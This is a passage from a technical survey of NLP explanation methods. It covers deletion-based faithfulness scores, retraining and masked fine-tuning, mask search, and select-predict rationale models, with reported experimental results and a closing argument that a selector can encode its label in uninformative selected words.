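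Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, includes each text in a batch twice, once complete and once damaged, with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens left. Both copies have the same label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

LIME's average comprehensiveness on MultiRC also fell, from 39.75 points for ordinary classifiers to 28.57 for those with Counterfactual Training. (These figures can't be compared with the 0.213 above, because they are based on probabilities multiplied by 100 and averaged over different sizes from ERASER's.) Hase and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar text it is easier to find words whose removal sends the probability to an extreme. That is plausible, but a model trained on text with words removed could also learn to predict from whatever words remain, which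 would lower its comprehensiveness too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Redundant evidence, retraining and masked fine-tuning

Deletion can also understate a word's influence. Madsen, Meade and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a classifier relies on "great" but can also use "liked", deleting "great" may hardly change its output. The comprehensiveness of a highlight containing only "great" would then be near zero, even though the model used the word.

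Retraining was an early answer to the problem of unfamiliar text. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers remove an explanation method's top-ranked tokens from both the training and test data, train a new model on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. If the method found important tokens, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. ROAR comes from image classification. Lyu and colleagues report that retrained models there stayed fairly accurate even with 90% of the input features removed, so some of the accuracy lost in tests without retraining may come from the unfamiliar input.

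Redundancy is a bigger problem for ROAR than for a test on a fixed model, because the retrained model can learn to use "liked" even if the old one didn't use it. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the scores after each round. They mask a tenth of the tokens, retrain, score the remaining tokens with the new model, and use those scores to choose the next tenth to mask. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, so the next round removes it. On an artificial problem with 16 features, where only four carry information and those four are redundant with one another, the recursive version matched the correct order of removal and plain ROAR did worse.

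They applied it to four scoring methods, eight datasets and two kinds of model, RoBERTa and an older network with a single attention layer. No method was consistently the best. For example, whether attention beat random removal depended on the model and the task. On a dataset of long medical records about diabetes, gradient scores looked faithful only with the recursive version, which suggests that redundancy had hidden their faithfulness.

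Two of the same researchers later criticized retraining. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object that it takes a lot of computation, leaks the correct label into the new training data, and measures a different model from the one in question. The last objection seems decisive for explaining a particular decision. For example, a bank that must explain how its model treated an applicant learns little from the accuracy of ten retrained models.

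They instead train the model once, on both complete and masked texts. During fine-tuning, half of each batch stays complete. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate anywhere between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. BERT-style models are originally trained with mask tokens, but usually at rates of only 12 or 15%, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken their ability to handle them. The researchers then check whether the masked test texts resemble the model's training inputs by comparing its internal vectors for them with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts. This kind of statistical test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.

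With RoBERTa models and 16 datasets, methods that mask tokens were generally more faithful than gradient methods. They had an advantage because the test also masks tokens, but the model had now been trained on such inputs. The approach doesn't help with a classifier already trained in the usual way, so it has to be planned before training.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the same requirement into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution has to predict the effects of changing the input, and the changes have to be of a kind that appeared in training. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and uses "soft" versions of both scores, which blank out a random part of each token's vector instead of removing the token. For soft sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps each number in its vector with probability 0.8. This avoids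 broken sentences, but a vector for "superb" with a fifth of its numbers blanked out doesn't correspond to any word, so the input may be no closer to the training data than a broken sentence is.

Plain deletion scores are still used. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six large language models, though it acknowledges that deleting tokens can shift the distribution.

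### Sufficiency as the effect of the surrounding text

Even with familiar inputs, it isn't obvious how to interpret a highlight's sufficiency score. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) asked whether the human highlights with good sufficiency scores are also the ones models can learn from.

The researchers used six datasets. One labels whether a sentence contains an argument, one covers sentiment in snippets of film reviews, one covers hate speech, and one is e-SNLI. For the other two, they turned existing grammatical and named-entity labels into questions such as whether a sentence mentions a person. With variants, this made 14 tasks. The share of tokens highlighted ranges from 1% for some grammatical tasks to 46% for the film snippets. They fine-tuned four small transformers three times per task: BERT and ModernBERT, which read in both directions,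 and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read from left to right.

The full text and the highlight differ only in the words that nobody marked, so Kamp and colleagues propose reading sufficiency as a measure of those words' effect, which they call contextual impact. In one snippet, the model gives the highlight "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the complete text. The score is negative because the unmarked words lower that probability. In the invented review, the 0.05 is the combined effect of "The plot is thin but the". Sufficiency can't show whether those six words hardly matter or whether "thin" and "but" have opposite effects that nearly cancel out.

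The averages also depended on the model. With identical highlights, BERT's averages were positive on most tasks, while ModernBERT's were mostly negative. A value of 0.05 therefore means little by itself. Masking the unmarked words instead of removing them barely changed the scores.

Contrary to their expectation, Kamp and colleagues found that models were no more likely to classify a text correctly when its highlight was nearly sufficient, and some were less likely to. In the tasks where training on highlights had helped most, BERT was correct more often on the tenth of texts with the highest contextual impact than on the tenth with the lowest, by 62 percentage points. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that a high contextual impact score reflects how the context interacts with the highlight, and that a low one doesn't show that the highlight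 is informative.

Part of this pattern probably follows from arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted label. With two classes, a score can be above 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which makes its prediction correct, and a score can be below −0.5 only if that prediction is wrong. In a plot for BERT on argument detection, they report thresholds at exactly these values. Their interpretation of sufficiency still holds because it follows from the formula, but the gaps at the extremes are weak evidence for it.

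To see whether highlights help a model learn, they trained its attention toward the human markings. The training loss becomes

L = L<sub>task</sub>(y, ŷ) + L<sub>attention</sub>(a, â)

The first term penalizes wrong labels. The second penalizes the distance between the human mask a and the model's last-layer attention weights â. The test texts had no markings.

The results were mixed. Average performance rose on 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The improvement was consistent across runs in 83% of those cases for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo, though three runs per task is a small sample. The most useful gain was on arguments about topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14%, from 0.692 to about 0.79. That is close to the 0.808 it reached on familiar topics without any highlights. Pythia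 got 7% worse on the same task. BERT's score didn't change on the film snippets, the task most similar to the movie reviews.

Kamp and colleagues found that a highlight's sufficiency score was little help in predicting any of this. BERT seemed to gain more on datasets with better sufficiency scores, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on only six data points and could easily be due to chance. They also trained models to pick out the marked tokens, and the models' success was unrelated to sufficiency.

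For hate speech, where several people had marked each text, they compared highlights containing every word that anyone marked with highlights containing only the words that everyone marked. The broader highlights had lower contextual impact, which is unsurprising because a longer highlight leaves less context to have an effect. The broader highlights also mostly helped training more, which suggests that words on which annotators disagree can still be useful.

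### Searching for the mask itself

Since every mask gets a deletion score, a program can look for the mask with the best score without scoring individual tokens. It could try all 512 masks for nine tokens, but a full review has too many to try, so it has to search. Hase and colleagues start ten searches from random masks, change each mask slightly, and keep a change if the score improves. When both methods were allowed about 1,000 runs of the model, their search beat LIME on sufficiency for every dataset in their main comparison. Even trying masks at random beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons.

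On MultiRC, the search reached a sufficiency of −10.17 points for ordinary classifiers, so the model was about ten points more confident when given only the selected words than when given the full passage. This does not necessarily mean that the model relied on those words when given the full passage.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use gradients to search. Their method, MaRC, gives each word i a mask value λ<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and blends the text x with an uninformative input b, made of the padding tokens that fill up short texts in training:

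x̃ = λ·x + (1 − λ)·b

The complement x̃ᶜ swaps the two, so that it keeps whatever x̃ hides. MaRC then adjusts the mask, leaving the model unchanged, to minimize

−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + Ω<sub>λ</sub> + Ω<sub>σ</sub>

Here L is the score for class c, for instance the logarithm of its probability. The first term rewards masks that keep this score high when the model is given the selected words, and the second rewards masks that leave little support for c in the remaining words. Ω<sub>λ</sub> penalizes masks that keep a lot of text. Ω<sub>σ</sub> favors masks that give neighboring words similar values, which could bring "is" into the highlight along with "acting" and "superb".

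Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a BERT classifier for the movie reviews, trained only on labels. MaRC agreed with human markings better than the other attribution methods they tried. Its token F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.436 for LIME, and its lead was larger on a measure that counts whole matching phrases. Its comprehensiveness was 0.518 and its sufficiency 0.028. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and averages each one's effect, did better on both. Masking out stretches of text directly did slightly better on sufficiency, and one version of integrated gradients did slightly better on comprehensiveness. So a method can score near the top on both human agreement and deletion tests, though attention in ERASER did not.

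These numbers are much higher than ERASER's. For example, LIME's comprehensiveness on movie reviews is 0.496 here and 0.187 in ERASER. But they come from a different classifier and are averaged differently, over the top 5% to 95% of words in steps of 5 percentage points.

MaRC also scores well on deletion tests partly because it is optimized to produce sufficient and comprehensive highlights. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the complement term from its objective, comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304. Removing the preference for smooth masks raised comprehensiveness slightly, to 0.535, but lowered the phrase-matching score from 0.163 to 0.091. Favoring readable phrases evidently reduces comprehensiveness only a little. MaRC takes two to three minutes per text for BERT, which is too slow for most live uses.

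Optimizing the input also makes unfamiliar text a bigger problem, since a search can find odd inputs that produce extreme outputs. Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise and favor smooth masks to prevent this, and they chose padding because the model learns to treat it as uninformative. But padding normally comes after a text, and an ordinary classifier has not been trained on reviews with padding in the middle, or on vectors halfway between padding and "superb".

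## Training experiments with models that select words before predicting

In a select-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and chooses a highlight, and a predictor then reads only the highlight. If the selector marks "acting is superb" in the nine-word review, the predictor receives only those three words. Changing "thin" to "brilliant" would not change the predictor's output as long as the selector still marked the same words. This follows from the model's design, so establishing it doesn't require a deletion test.

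The design also avoids the problem of unfamiliar text because the predictor, unlike an ordinary classifier, is trained on fragments like "acting is superb". The predictor's probability for the fragment is the model's actual output. The predictor can be arbitrarily complex because it receives only the selected words. A BERT predictor, for example, mixes information between "acting" and "superb" but can't draw on the rest of the text. DeYoung and colleagues consider such models inherently faithful if the selector and predictor are independent, and report only their agreement with human highlights.

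This certainty applies only to the predictor's step. The selector reads all nine words, so "thin" may have affected which words it marked. The selector could even determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't show why the selector chose a highlight or how the predictor used it. For example, the highlight would still show three words if "superb" alone settled the prediction.

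Designers also have to remove the unselected words before the predictor mixes information between positions, because the last-layer vector for "superb" may contain information from "thin". Some models replace unselected words with zeros instead of deleting them. The predictor has no access to those words, but it can still detect their positions.

### Training a selector without marked words

Most datasets have labels but no highlights, so the selector has no examples of which words to choose. Lei and colleagues train it through the predictor's errors. Their selector is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask z. The draws are independent in one version, while in another each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select phrases.

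The predictor, enc, reads the selected words of the text x and predicts a rating, which the training procedure compares with the true rating y. The cost of a mask is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z<sub>t</sub> + λ₂ Σ |z<sub>t</sub> − z<sub>t−1</sub>|

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second charges λ₁ for every selected word, and the third charges λ₂ for every break, meaning a point where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back. For the running review, the penalties are:

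| Marked words | Mask | Words | Breaks | Penalty if λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Penalty if λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 000000001 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| acting is superb | 000000111 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| acting, superb | 000000101 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| thin, superb | 000100001 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| the whole review | 111111111 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With equal weights, the three-word phrase has a lower penalty than "thin" and "superb", which are two words but create three breaks. Adding "is" to "acting" and "superb" also lowers the penalty, though "is" probably doesn't help the prediction. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their beer-review experiments on highlights, which favors phrases more strongly. An empty mask has no penalty, so only the prediction error keeps the selector from choosing no words.

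Training minimizes the expected loss, which is the average loss over all masks, weighted by the selector's probability of drawing each one. Networks are usually trained by following the gradient of the loss back through every step, but this fails at the mask because a sampled mask does not change smoothly. Raising the selection probability of "superb" from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the mask unchanged and occasionally flips a 0 to a 1. The expected loss changes smoothly, but computing it exactly would mean running the predictor on every possible mask. A beer review of average length has about 145 words and therefore more than 10<sup>43</sup> masks.

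Lei and colleagues therefore rewrite the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters θ as another average:

∂E[cost] / ∂θ = E[cost(z, x, y) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ]

The right-hand side requires only the loss for each sampled mask and the gradient of that mask's log-probability, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. Researchers call this estimate a score-function gradient, and REINFORCE is the best-known algorithm that uses it.

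Suppose that "superb" is the only undecided word in a review, with a selection probability of 0.5, and that the loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.9 without it (invented figures). The selector computes this probability by applying a sigmoid function to a raw score, s. The gradient of the draw's log-probability with respect to s is 0.5 if the word is selected and −0.5 if it isn't. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding loss gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, which average −0.175. Because the average is negative, raising s lowers the expected loss, so training should make "superb" more likely to be selected. But a single sample that includes "superb" gives +0.10, which makes the word less likely to be selected. Averaging out such errors takes many samples, and a real review has over a hundred undecided words at once. The predictor doesn't have this problem because its gradient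 can be computed by ordinary backpropagation once the mask is fixed.

### What precision means for the beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested the model on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. Beers rated highly for one aspect are usually rated highly for the others (the average correlation is 63.5%), so a model could predict the appearance rating from praise for the smell. To prevent this, the researchers kept only reviews whose rating for the target aspect was hard to predict from the other ratings, about 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. They dropped taste because it remained too closely correlated with the overall rating.

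Annotators had labeled each sentence in 994 test reviews with the aspect it describes. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall in sentences about the target aspect. The table gives precision, followed by the percentage of the text selected.

| | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words and word pairs | 38.3 (13) | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) |
| Attention weights | 80.6 (13) | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) |
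| Selector, independent draws | 94.8 (13) | 93.8 (7) | 79.3 (7) |
| Selector, dependent draws | 96.3 (14) | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) |

The selector finds the right topic much more reliably than attention does, even though it was trained without sentence annotations. However, precision counts "a" as correct just as it does "ruby" if both are in a sentence about appearance. Precision doesn't measure whether the selected words express the rating, or how many relevant words the selector missed. The result also depends on the training data, which was filtered in a way that made words about the wrong aspect less useful for prediction.

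The predictor's error was close to that of a model reading the full text, even when the selector kept only a few words. Lei and colleagues also trained the model to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum where questions often contain irrelevant detail. They scored it by mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions rank near the top. A model reading the full body of each question scored 53.0 on the test questions. The selector with dependent draws scored 54.6 with about 12% of the words and 55.6 with about 33%. Using only the titles, which are summaries written by people, scored higher still, at 60.0.

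### Masks that carry a gradient

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that ordinary training can handle. For each word, their selector outputs two numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a probability distribution. The procedure then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)<sup>1/b</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

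t = l + (r − l)k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line gives a number between 0 and 1. The second stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, for instance from l = −0.1 to r = 1.1, and the third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result h is the word's mask value. With a = b = 0.5, u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06, so the mask value is exactly 0. For u = 0.5 the mask value is 0.575, and for u = 0.9 it is exactly 1. Over many draws, about 16% of values are 0 and 21% are 1.

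All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the selector. If a fixed u gives a mask value between 0 and 1, a small change in a or b changes that value slightly, so the gradient can pass through. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls this approach reparameterization and contrasts it with Lei and colleagues' score-function estimator.

The formula also gives the expected number of selected words, which is the sum of each word's probability of having a mask value above 0. Bastings and colleagues use this to specify in advance how much text the model should select, and training adjusts the weight of the length penalty until the model selects that amount. Lei and colleagues had to try different weights and check how much text the model selected with each.

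On the beer reviews, precision rose to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, with the same amounts of text selected (13%, 7% and 7%). Bastings and colleagues also rebuilt Lei and colleagues' model and got 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, so most of the improvement was on palate. Because the mask is no longer strictly binary, a word with a mask value of 0.575 reaches the predictor as a weakened vector, which a highlight can't easily show. Words with a value of 0 are still excluded.

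### An information bottleneck over sentences

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select whole sentences. They start from a general principle, the information bottleneck, according to which the highlight should contain as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. For a mask m over sentences, they turn this into the objective

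E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σ<sub>j</sub> KL[p(m<sub>j</sub> | x) ‖ r(m<sub>j</sub>)]

The first term is the predictor's loss when it reads only the selected sentences. In the second term, p(m<sub>j</sub> | x) is the selector's probability for sentence j, and r(m<sub>j</sub>) is a fixed prior probability π, such as the share of text that people usually mark. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far p is from r, and β sets the weight of this divergence.

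If the prior π is 0.2, a sentence with a selection probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the KL term. A sentence at 0.9 adds 1.15, so a probability that high is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. A sentence at 0.01 adds 0.18. Under a plain length penalty, dropping another sentence always lowers the loss unless the prediction gets worse, but the KL term stops pushing selection probabilities down once they reach π. Paranjape and colleagues point out that the term doesn't strictly remove information, because a mask that always selects everything would be independent of the input and still reveal all of it. They rule this out by keeping π below 0.5.

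They tried REINFORCE but found it quite unstable, so they use the Gumbel-Softmax method instead. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and passes the result through a smooth function. A setting called the temperature controls how close the outputs are to 0 or 1.

The table gives F1 scores for the label, times 100, on two of their datasets.

| | Movie reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.0 | 66.8 |
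| Length penalty | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| Length penalty that stops at the target length | 81.8 | 61.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 84.0 | 62.1 |

More than half of the improvement over the plain penalty comes from setting a target length. The bottleneck adds another 2.2 points on movie reviews and 0.4 on MultiRC. The full-text score for movie reviews is lower than in other studies, perhaps because the model reads at most 512 tokens and the average review has 774.

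Agreement with human highlights was also better than with the two penalties, but still low, with a token F1 of 27.5 for movie reviews and 24.9 for MultiRC. The full-text model scored higher, at 35.1 and 29.1, presumably because its "highlight" is the entire text. If so, marking every word would have matched the annotators better than the trained selector did.

### FRESH and its three separate parts

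Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three parts:

1. A support model, which reads complete texts and learns to predict the label. An attribution method then scores its input tokens.
2. An extractor, which turns the scores into a highlight. It can be a simple rule, such as keeping the best contiguous span, or a separate model trained to imitate that rule.
3. A classifier, which trains on the highlights and their labels and makes the final prediction. It never reads a complete text.

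If the support model gave the running review the scores in the earlier heat map, the rule that keeps the best three-token span would pass "acting is superb" to the classifier. The scores don't have to be faithful to the support model. If they are wrong, the classifier may get worse evidence and make more mistakes, but it can still use only the words in the highlight. FRESH can therefore use attention scores despite their poor results in deletion tests. The highlight explains the classifier's prediction, but it may be a bad explanation of the support model's.

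Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with versions of the two jointly trained methods rebuilt around BERT. The figures below are macro F1 scores (the average of the classes' F1 scores) over five random starts, for the best variant of each method. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, AGNews contains news items sorted by topic, and this version of Evidence Inference uses only abstracts.

| Dataset | Share of text selected | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
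|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Movie reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

On movie reviews, FRESH nearly matches the full-text model with less than a third of the text. That is still more than 200 tokens, which is long for an explanation and can repeat evidence. SST sentences have 17 tokens on average, so FRESH keeps only three or four when it selects 20% of the text, and its score falls by nine points.

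The jointly trained model's main weakness was that its results varied so much. On SST, one variant of Lei and colleagues' model scored anywhere from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random start, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. To tune the jointly trained model, Jain and colleagues tried 20 combinations of its two penalty weights, many of which produced a selector that chose all of the text or none. They had to repeat the search for each new highlight length. FRESH has no such weights to tune, but it requires training two or three models for each task.

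Bastings and colleagues' method could probably score higher than it did here. Jain and colleagues kept the original settings and trained only the top two layers of BERT, and they note that zeroing out words may disrupt a transformer when its lower layers can't adapt. They also fixed the highlight length at test time for both jointly trained models, because the models tended to select either every word or none.

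### A high score with the wrong highlights

DeYoung and colleagues had similar trouble in ERASER, where they trained a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' model. They measured agreement with human highlights using token F1 and a stricter score for whole spans. The stricter score counts a selected span as a match if the tokens it shares with a human span make up more than half of the tokens covered by the two spans together. If a person marks "acting is superb" and the model marks only "superb", they share one token out of three, so the span doesn't count as a match, but the token F1 is 0.5.

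On movie reviews, the model trained only on labels reached a task F1 of 0.920, compared with 0.970 for ERASER's full-text classifier. Its token F1 was 0.322 and its span score was 0.012, so it selected a fair number of words that people also marked, but its phrases almost never came close to matching theirs. Presumably it picked scattered words, which can be enough to predict sentiment but are hard to read as an explanation. The penalty on breaks is supposed to prevent this, but the model can still select isolated words if they reduce the prediction error by more than the added penalty.

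On MultiRC, training collapsed and both agreement scores were 0.000, which DeYoung and colleagues attribute to the REINFORCE-style training. The task F1 was still 0.648, only slightly below the full-text classifier's 0.655. The selector must have chosen almost nothing, or only sentences that nobody had marked, because keeping the whole passage would have included the human highlight and given a positive token F1. If the predictor could still read the question and the candidate answer, as it can in FRESH, it may have reached 0.648 with little help from the passage.

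This weakens the MultiRC result for FRESH as well. FRESH scored 0.67 with the selected 20% of the text, compared with 0.68 for the full text. If a model can score almost as well without useful evidence from the passage, this small difference is weak evidence that the highlight holds what the model needs. The passage does contain more evidence than these models use. When Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a predictor on only the human highlights, its F1 on MultiRC rose to 76.6, from 66.8 with the full text.

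### Supervision from human highlights

Training the selector on human highlights is one way to prevent such a collapse. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes the selector for disagreeing with the human mask. On MultiRC, the token F1 rose from 0.000 to 0.456 and the span score rose to 0.271, while the task F1 barely changed, from 0.648 to 0.655. On movie reviews, the span score rose from 0.012 to 0.124, but the token F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.285, possibly because annotators marked the training reviews sparingly and the test reviews exhaustively.

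The BERT-to-BERT pipeline trains two models separately, one to select sentences and one to predict the label. The first BERT model learns from human highlights to decide whether each sentence belongs in the highlight. The second learns to predict the label from the human highlights alone. At test time, the second model instead receives the sentences that the first one selects, so its input can contain selection errors that were absent from its training data.

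| | Task F1 | Span score | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| MultiRC | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
| Movie reviews | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 |

The pipeline does well on FEVER, where annotators marked whole sentences and a claim often needs only a few of them. Its task F1 there is slightly above the full-text classifier's 0.870. It does badly on movie reviews, where annotators marked phrases. If an annotator marks three words of a twenty-word sentence, the pipeline can't match the highlight because it selects either the whole sentence or none of it.

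Human highlights are expensive, so Paranjape and colleagues tried using them for only a quarter of the training examples. They replaced the information term in their objective with a loss for missing the highlighted sentences. On MultiRC, the task F1 rose from 62.1 to 66.4, almost as high as with the full text, and the token F1 rose from 24.9 to 54.0. Their own BERT-to-BERT pipeline, which learned from all the highlights, had a token F1 of 41.2. They conclude that a modest number of human highlights can close the gap to a full-text model, but on movie reviews the task F1 rose only from 84.0 to 85.4, compared with 91.0 for the full-text model.

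Jain and colleagues found less benefit. Giving FRESH's extractor human highlights for 20, 50 or 100% of the training data improved accuracy slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. With the same supervision, Lei and colleagues' model improved considerably on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC. Unlike the models in Jain and colleagues' study, Paranjape and colleagues' selector chooses whole sentences, as the annotators did, and perhaps that makes human highlights easier to learn from.

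When a selector is trained on human annotations, high overlap with them shows that it has learned to imitate annotators, not that the marked words were also the most useful ones for the predictor. Unselected words are guaranteed to stay out of the prediction however the selector was trained.

### Self-training with a classifier that reads everything

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) gives up that guarantee to make training easier. It uses a single transformer that reads the complete text and outputs both the class probabilities and a mask for each class. To train the masks, the method blends the text with padding as in MaRC, making one version that keeps the marked words and one that hides them. MaRC searches for a new mask for every text, while this model learns from many texts to output masks directly. The model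 learns to classify only from complete texts, not from the altered versions, so its predictions remain those of a classifier trained on normal input.

The mask is designed to favor phrases. For each word i, the model outputs a weight w<sub>i</sub> and a width σ<sub>i</sub>, and the word adds w<sub>i</sub> · exp(−d²/σ<sub>i</sub>) to the score of a word d positions away. If "superb" has a weight of 4 and a width of 4, it adds 3.1 to the score of "is", one word away, and 1.5 to that of "acting", two words away. A sigmoid converts each word's total score into a mask value between 0 and 1. This design replaces a penalty on breaks in the selection, which Brinner and Zarrieß found ineffective because stronger versions soon led the model to select everything or nothing.

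The experiments used the movie reviews and INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, labeled with the hypotheses each paper addresses. Separate masks for each class are useful for INAS because an abstract can have several labels. The baselines included Lei and colleagues' design, four later select-predict methods, and attribution methods applied to an ordinary classifier. In the table, the phrase score measures overlap with human phrases when the model marks as many words as the annotators did.

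| Movie reviews | Task F1 | Token F1 | Phrase score | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 0.975 | 0.544 | 0.195 | 0.851 | −0.029 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.066 | 0.210 | −0.024 |
| MaRC, on an ordinary classifier | 0.965 | 0.423 | 0.118 | 0.478 | 0.036 |
| Shapley value sampling, on an ordinary classifier | 0.965 | 0.426 | 0.020 | 0.827 | −0.029 |

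The highlights are much better, especially for phrases. On INAS, token F1 was 0.416, compared with 0.270 for Lei and colleagues' design, and comprehensiveness was 0.697, compared with 0.367. Sufficiency was worse, at 0.088 compared with −0.052. Brinner and Zarrieß's method classified slightly better than the ordinary classifier, but they attribute this to chance differences between training runs and don't claim an improvement.

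They write that the training makes the highlights faithful, but this needs testing because the classifier reads every word and could use any of them. The deletion scores are good evidence of faithfulness, though they overstate it somewhat because, as with MaRC, training optimizes nearly the same quantities. The self-trained model takes longer to train, but it produces its prediction and masks in one run, while MaRC and Shapley value sampling need hundreds of runs of the model for each text.

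### Learning to select from a larger model

In joint training, the selector needs a good predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good highlights to learn the task. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem and argue that it is worse for small models. Their method, REKD, first trains a large select-predict model as a teacher. A smaller student then learns from the labels and from the teacher at the same time:

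L = αL<sub>RE</sub> + (1 − α)L<sub>KD</sub>

L<sub>RE</sub> is the student's select-predict loss, which combines its prediction error with a penalty for missing a target highlight length. L<sub>KD</sub> penalizes differences from the teacher in each token's selection probability and in the predicted class probabilities. Dai and Goebel set α to 0.3, which gives L<sub>KD</sub> more weight. They use a version of Gumbel-Softmax in which the predictor always receives a binary mask, but the gradient is computed as if the mask were smooth. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student first imitates the teacher's soft probabilities and later its definite choices.

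The text experiments used 50,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, each cut to 256 tokens, with a target of selecting about 10% of the tokens. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| | Full text | Select-predict | Select-predict with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

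With about 26 tokens per review, both students did better than the same models given all 256 tokens and no teacher. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's highlights contain strong patterns that the small full-text models hadn't learned. That may be right, but the gain could also come from training on the teacher's class probabilities, which often helps a small classifier, and the full-text models had no teacher. The gain needed was also small, since selecting words without a teacher lowered the small models' accuracy by only 0.008 and 0.014.

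The gains were larger on images, where the model selects patches instead of words. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a small vision transformer that selected 15% of the patches improved from 0.889 to 0.968 with a teacher. Imitating only the teacher's selections gave 0.967, so nearly all the gain came from learning which patches to select. Imitating only the teacher's predictions gave 0.702, worse than having no teacher. Dai and Goebel didn't repeat this comparison on text.

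They also chose not to compare the highlights with human ones. They argue that if a model has learned from biased data to predict cancer from a hospital's name, highlighting that name is correct and useful, even if a doctor would mark something else. They therefore judge highlights by how accurate the predictions are at a given highlight length. This avoids penalizing a model for revealing a shortcut, but accuracy can't show whether the predictor used the meaning of the selected words or a signal hidden in the selection, which they acknowledge is possible.

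## Theoretical arguments about what the selected words can hide

A select-predict model with selector s and predictor p outputs p(s(x) ⊙ x) for a text x. The predictor receives only the selected words, but s(x) depends on the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect which words are selected.

Suppose a selector can classify reviews accurately by itself. It marks one "the" in each review it classifies as positive and one "is" in each review it classifies as negative. During training, the predictor learns that "the" goes with positive labels and "is" with negative ones, so it becomes exactly as accurate as the selector. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the selector marks the sixth word, "the", which gives the mask 000001000, and the predictor outputs "positive".

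This highlight is short. It is also sufficient and contains everything the predictor used, because the predictor produces the model's answer from it alone. But it explains nothing about the review. If someone changes "superb" to "dreadful", the selector marks "is" instead of "the" and the prediction becomes negative, even though both versions contain both words.

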